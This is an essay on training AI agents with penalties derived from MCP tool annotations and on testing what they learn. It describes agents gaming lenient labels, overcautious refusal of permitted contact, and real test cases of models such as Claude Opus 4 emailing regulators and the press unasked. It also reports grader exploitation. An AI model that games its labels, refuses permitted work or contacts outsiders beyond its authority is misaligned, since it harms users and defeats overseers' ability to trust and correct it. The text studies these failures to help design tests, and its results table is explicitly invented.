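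Egashira and colleagues tried something similar by alternating between their faulty checker and a perfect one. Using the perfect checker every tenth step was enough to recover runs that had only stopped improving, but runs that had collapsed needed it every second step. In most cases the models kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct answers. A contact penalty should be better at discouraging the unwanted behaviour, because the observed label penalises the message itself.

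## Testing what the agent learned from the labels

A good score after training doesn't show what the agent has learned. An agent that has stopped writing to strangers can get the same score as one that now reaches them through calendar invitations, as in the five-tool calculation. The developer therefore needs separate tests, scored from the environment's delivery records, and should decide beforehand which failures to look for.

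### Four failures and their signs

The agent may **switch to tools with lenient labels when it contacts outsiders**. The training label then marks fewer and fewer of these contacts, while the delivery log records about as many messages to outsiders as before.

The agent may **avoid outside contact even when the user asks for it**. It might leave the email to Ana as a draft, ask for permission it already has, or say that it can't send messages. Such an agent would score perfectly on tests for unauthorised contact, but it would succeed less often on tasks that require contact and about as often as before on other tasks.

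If the model can see the annotations, the agent may rely on them instead of judging the likely effect of a call. For example, it might send messages freely through a tool with `openWorldHint` set to false, even though the tool has a field for an outside recipient, and hesitate to use a calculator with the hint set to true. A developer can detect this by editing the hint without changing the tool and checking whether the agent's behaviour changes.

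The agent may also **behave well only with the tools it trained on**. For example, it might ask before calling `send_email`, which it used thousands of times in training, but call an unfamiliar `dispatch_notice` without asking, even though both tools do the same thing. Unauthorised contact would then be rare with familiar tools but common with new ones.

An agent can have several of these faults at once. Excessive caution can hide the others, because an agent that contacts nobody won't make contact through lenient or unfamiliar tools.

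### Whether the model sees the annotations

Hosts differ in which text they pass to an agent, and the agent can't follow text it doesn't receive. MCP's early documentation presented annotations as information for the interface. *Add documentation for tool annotations* lists providing this information "without affecting model context" as their first purpose. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also treats annotations as help for the host, and notes that models choose tools almost entirely by name and description.

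A host can still copy the hints into the description, where the model will read them. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, found that their first trained models had not received the environment's declarations and saw only each tool's name, description and parameters. Before interpreting any test, the developer should save the exact text the model receives and search it for the hints. Checking the host's approval settings instead is not enough. *When Neither Side Confirms* reports that a destructive hint did not affect whether 39 of 41 hosts asked for approval, but their models may still have seen it.

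An agent that can't see the hints can still learn by trial and error which tools incur a penalty. But it has to learn this separately for each tool, and what it learns helps little with a new tool unless the name looks familiar.

If the agent can see the text that determines its penalties, however, it can learn a general rule that messages through closed-world tools are not penalized. This rule predicts the penalty correctly throughout training, even for tools the agent has never called, and the agent can still apply it after release, when strangers write the hints. A tool's author could then make the agent less careful by changing one word in a hint from true to false.

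Scoring actual deliveries removes most of this problem, because a visible hint is then only one piece of evidence about what a call will do. The developer can also deliberately give some training tools wrong hints while still scoring deliveries, which gives the agent a reason to check the hint against the tool's description and inputs. Nobody appears to have tested whether agents learn to do this.

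### Swapping the annotations

The most direct test for text-following changes the annotation and keeps everything else fixed:

1. Write new task pairs like those used in training, with outside contact permitted in only one of each pair.
2. Prepare two versions of each tool, one with `openWorldHint` set to true and one with it set to false. Keep the name, description, inputs and code identical.
3. Prepare a control version with an irrelevant note of about the same length, such as a typical response time.
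4. Run the trained agent on every task with every version, and count contacts from the delivery log.
5. Compare the versions tool by tool as well as on average.

Some difference is reasonable if a tool is called `sync_record` and has a vague description, because the hint may be the best evidence the agent has. The name and inputs of `send_email` already make its effect obvious, so changing its hint should make almost no difference.

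To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in unauthorised contact from 10% to 20%, the developer needs about 200 runs of each version. Detecting a rise from 10% to 12% with the same probability takes about 3,800 runs of each. Using the same tasks for both versions reduces these numbers somewhat.

The nearest published experiment concerns a tool's power rather than its reach. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, gave eight models 544 tasks, each with three ordinary tools and three needlessly powerful ones. Any of the six could complete the task, but the first call to each ordinary tool returned a temporary error. In one condition, every tool description ended with a note on the tool's privilege, such as "administer, cost 9/10".

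Without the note, Qwen3.5-397B used a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones in 38.4% of tasks. The note cut this to 19.1%, while the rate with a control note about response times was 42.5%, so the content of the note mattered. But the note mostly just delayed the use of powerful tools. The model usually tried all three ordinary tools once and then used a powerful one, and the share of tasks it completed without any powerful tool rose only from 18.8% to 21.5%. Adding an explicit instruction to prefer the least privilege raised that share to 51.1%. A contact test should likewise follow each run to the end instead of recording only the agent's first choice.

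Parkinson and colleagues also replaced 30% of the costs with random values in a smaller test on two models, and most of the effect remained. This is encouraging for imperfect hints, but the results need to be compared tool by tool because an average can't show what the models did with the tools that had wrong costs.

### New tools with wrong labels

The developer should keep some tools out of training and give part of them labels known to be wrong. A booking tool that emails outside guests could have `openWorldHint` set to false, for instance, and a private notebook could have it set to true. This gives four groups to compare:

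| | Correct hint | Wrong hint |
|---|---|---|
| Tool used in training | the behaviour that training rewarded | effect of the hint on a familiar tool |
| New tool | whether the habit carries over | whether the agent notices the likely effect |

If the agent does badly with new tools regardless of their hints, it probably learned habits specific to particular tools. If it does badly only when the hint is wrong, it is probably following the hint's text. The new tools should differ from the old ones in more than name, but renaming a familiar tool is an easy extra test of whether the habit depends on the name.

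### Contacts through tools declared safe

During training, the developer can track the share of the agent's observed contacts that go through tools whose declarations imply no contact. This share will rise if the agent is shifting its messages to those tools.

The share of unauthorised contacts made through tools wrongly declared safe can also rise because training reduced contacts through other tools. Suppose an untrained agent makes 80 unauthorised contacts through correctly labelled tools and 20 through tools wrongly declared safe. If training cuts the 80 to 10 and the 20 stay the same, the share rises from 20% to 67%, although the agent has not shifted any contacts to the mislabelled tools. If the 20 had risen to 90, the agent would have learned to use the mislabelled tools instead. The developer therefore needs the counts as well as the share, and should count permitted contacts separately.

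The share of *calls* that go to tools declared safe is a poor test of what the agent learned from the labels. In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, at least 52.8% of the tools were declared read-only, or 26.0% when the dominant publisher's tools are excluded. Any agent that looks things up will call such tools often.

Studies of AI judges use a similar check. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) scored a model every 20 training steps with the judge that supplied the reward and with a stronger judge from another model family. It tracked the gap between the two scores and the fraction of criteria that only the training judge accepted. For contact labels, regularly comparing declared and observed labels already gives the corresponding fraction. It also shows when the agent's behaviour began to change, so the developer can go back to an earlier version of the model.

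### Tasks that require contact

About half the test tasks should require the agent to message an outsider, and the request should explicitly permit it. The agent succeeds only if the right person receives the right content. If it fails, the developer should record whether it refused, stopped at a draft, asked for permission it already had, or made a mistake, since a wrong address needs a different fix from a refusal.

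The scheme in *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) is easy to adapt. It sorts long interactions with tool-using agents into safe completion, correct refusal, unsafe completion, over-refusal and indeterminate cases, such as those where a tool failed. The same words can be a correct refusal or an over-refusal depending on whether the policy permitted the action, so we learn little from counting refusals alone.

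### Reading the results together

The table gives invented results for an untrained agent and five trained ones. The three middle columns show the share of tasks with unauthorised contact according to the delivery log. The hints on the new tools are correct.

| Agent | Unauthorised contact by the training label | By the log | By the log, contact tools' hints set to closed-world | By the log, new tools | Success when contact is required |
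|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 24% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 80% |
| A | 3% | 25% | 26% | 27% | 79% |
| B | 3% | 3% | 3% | 4% | 35% |
| C | 3% | 4% | 22% | 8% | 78% |
| D | 3% | 4% | 5% | 24% | 80% |
| E | 3% | 4% | 5% | 6% | 79% |

All five trained agents score equally well on the training label. Agent A has moved its messages to tools that the label doesn't mark. B has the fewest contacts in every column, but only the last column shows that it no longer sends messages the user wants. C becomes less careful when the hint changes, and D is careful only with familiar tools. E behaves as the developer hoped.

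Real results will be less tidy, and small differences may be due to chance. If each figure comes from 200 tasks, the margin of error is about three percentage points at 4% and about six at 25%. C's rise from 4% to 22% is clear, but its 8% with new tools could easily be due to chance.

### Training on declared effects

No published experiment appears to have trained an agent on rewards computed from MCP annotations. Parkinson and colleagues could not even find an evaluation of whether agents use the hints.

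Kovalenko and Redchych come closest, with a simulated office in which every tool declares whether it only computes, reads, writes or does something destructive, a category that includes sending email. A program checks the declarations against each run and detects any destructive call that the user hasn't confirmed. They used this to prepare correct example runs, which small models learned to imitate.

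With the office tools, Qwen3-4B made 94 unconfirmed destructive calls in 498 tasks before training and essentially none afterward. Its success also rose from 32% to 100% when users asked it to cancel an event and said it did not need to ask first, so training had not made it hesitant.

The researchers gave the model a simulated shop with 17 tools it had never seen, where the destructive actions were paying, cancelling and refunding. The untrained model made 7 unconfirmed destructive calls in 547 tasks, and the trained one made 24. A version trained with the declared effects shown in the tool descriptions, and with some of the tools renamed, made 19. The improvement in violations per task was not statistically significant. This is good evidence that a model can learn to be careful only with particular tools, and that showing it correct declarations does not necessarily prevent this.

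Unconfirmed calls also rose in three other small models, from 1, 2 and 2 before training to 45, 6 and 39 after. These comparisons are weaker because the untrained versions completed only 8% to 14% of the shop tasks and so had fewer chances to make a destructive call.

The study also contains a case of excessive caution. In one version of the training, 10% of the office tasks lacked the tool they needed, and the model learned to decline them. Falcon3-3B, one of the small models, made 6.20 calls per shop task after the standard training but only 0.01 after this version. It committed no safety violations, but its success rate fell from 35.4% to 17.4%. In Qwen3-4B, the same training reduced the total number of calls but raised the number of unconfirmed destructive ones from 24 to 42.

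These results don't settle what effect training with a reward would have. The models had at most four billion parameters, they learned from examples instead of rewards, and the main comparisons used one training run each. The declarations were also correct by construction, so the study can't show what a model would learn from incorrect ones. Kovalenko and Redchych list reinforcement learning with their checking program as future work.

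### Agents that contacted outsiders unasked

In tests, large commercial models have contacted third parties without being asked to, though none of these tests involved annotations. Anthropic described the best-known case in its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, its report on pre-release tests. The model was managing information for a simulated pharmaceutical company and found evidence of fraud in a clinical trial. A simulated user had asked a simple, loosely related question. Before the user could intervene, the model emailed US drug regulators and copied in the financial regulator's whistleblower address and a news organisation.

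The model's system prompt had included instructions to "act boldly in service of your values" and to follow its conscience even when that conflicted with routine procedures. Anthropic saw similar but less extreme actions with subtler prompts. A contact test should therefore include prompts that encourage initiative, and the developer has to decide beforehand whether such encouragement counts as permission. The safest answer seems to be no, since a general invitation to be bold doesn't specify a recipient.

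Anthropic also ran a classifier over 414 automated test conversations to find surprising, high-impact actions that nobody had directly prompted. The classifier found 58 for Claude Opus 4, compared with 36 for Claude Sonnet 4, 42 for Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 45 for Claude Sonnet 3.7. Many of the test scenarios gave the models an opportunity to misbehave, so the figures are more useful for comparing models than for predicting how often such actions occur in ordinary use.

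The problem persisted in later models. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* lists unauthorised emails among the behaviours in Anthropic's February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6. For the later Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found oversteps in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions and judged that they were aimed at finishing the user's task. At that rate, a million completions could still include nearly 100 oversteps.

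OpenAI tested whether models go beyond an authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in 0%. The result suggests that developers can greatly reduce this behaviour. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings. It also discusses models that reason about how they will be graded. Contact tests should therefore look like ordinary tasks, or the agent may behave well only because it recognises the test.

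### Agents that exploit their graders

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks that they could complete honestly or by exploiting a weakness in the grading. They exploited the grading in 0% to 13.9% of runs, depending on the model. The highest rate was for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained with reinforcement learning from a base model. DeepSeek-V3, which shares that base model but learned mainly from examples, had a rate of 0.6%. Because all of their later training differs, the comparison suggests but doesn't prove that reinforcement learning caused the difference.

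Newer models don't seem to try often to raise their scores without doing the intended work. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of long engineering tasks, 38 of 2,912 runs by fourteen models (1.3%) contained such an attempt. No attempt to tamper with the grader succeeded.

These low rates are only limited reassurance about contact labels. Reviewers can recognise tampering because it looks different from honest work. But an agent that adds a supplier to a calendar event is using an ordinary tool normally, and may not know that the label is wrong.

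*OPD Before RL* (2026) reports a closer parallel, in which a model undergoing reinforcement learning increasingly asserted that its answers met the grading criteria, even when they lacked the explanation the task required. Late in training, all eight answers to the same prompt received full marks in 41.2% of cases, and in those cases the score could no longer separate good answers from bad. A declared label would have the same defect once the agent made all its contacts through tools declared safe.

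Thaman also found that restricting what agents could reach in the environment cut exploitation by a relative 87.7% without lowering task success. This further supports storing the delivery log out of the agent's reach.

### Agents that became too careful

Asif and colleagues tested 13 models and found over-refusal rates from 7% to 33%. Models that refused more were not reliably safer. Mistral Large 3 had the highest rates of both over-refusal (33%) and unsafe completion (58%), while GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest of both (7% and 2%). Claude Opus 4.6 completed only 4% of unsafe requests but wrongly refused 17% of legitimate ones. A developer who measured only unauthorised contact would miss those wrongful refusals.

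Examples of restraint can make an agent hold back on tasks that don't call for it. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) placed refusals of other requests in the conversation before giving agents ordinary tasks. After 20 such examples, Llama-3.3-70B wrongly refused 12.8% of the tasks, up from 0.6%, while Qwen3-30B-A3B stayed below 1%. The effect differed widely between models, and it is only indirect evidence about training because the examples were in the prompt.

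*When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) describes earlier work that traces exaggerated caution to particular words rather than their meaning, and reports that its own agents were also sensitive to wording. `openWorldHint: true` in a tool's description could trigger the same caution if it preceded every penalty in training. The agent would then hesitate over a harmless web search as well as an email to a stranger, because both tools carry the annotation.

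A model can be safe without being overly cautious. In its report on Claude Opus 5, Anthropic found that the model still responded harmlessly to harmful requests at a high rate, and that its over-refusal rate was among the lowest of Anthropic's recent models. The tests used single requests in conversation, so an agent with a mail tool still needs its own test.

### The case for showing the hints

An agent may learn useful caution from a visible hint that is usually right, especially for tools whose names reveal little. In Parkinson and colleagues' experiment, a short note on each tool was easy to add and clearly changed what most of the models did, although it worked best with an instruction. Kovalenko and Redchych's small improvement also supports this, and they suspect that the model would have learned more if its training had included destructive tools with many different names.

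The hints can also be combined with other signals, so they don't have to catch every contact. Model Context Protocol's March 2026 post suggests using them as one input to a program that enforces a policy, and notes that they needn't be perfectly trustworthy if the program compares them with other signals. *Can You Undo It?* (2026), which classifies agents' actions by how reversible they are, ranks such signals. An explicit record for a tool overrides its annotations, trusted annotations decide where there is no record, and a tool with neither gets the same class as an open-world tool that writes. A training pipeline could rank observed deliveries above both the records and the annotations.

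Suppose the hints correctly label 90 of 100 tools that can contact outsiders, and a second source identifies 80% of such tools. If the two sources' errors are unrelated, together they miss only two tools. But if the second source is a language model that reads the same misleading descriptions, it may miss all ten tools that the hints mislabel. Delivery logs and source code avoid this problem because they don't rely on the descriptions.
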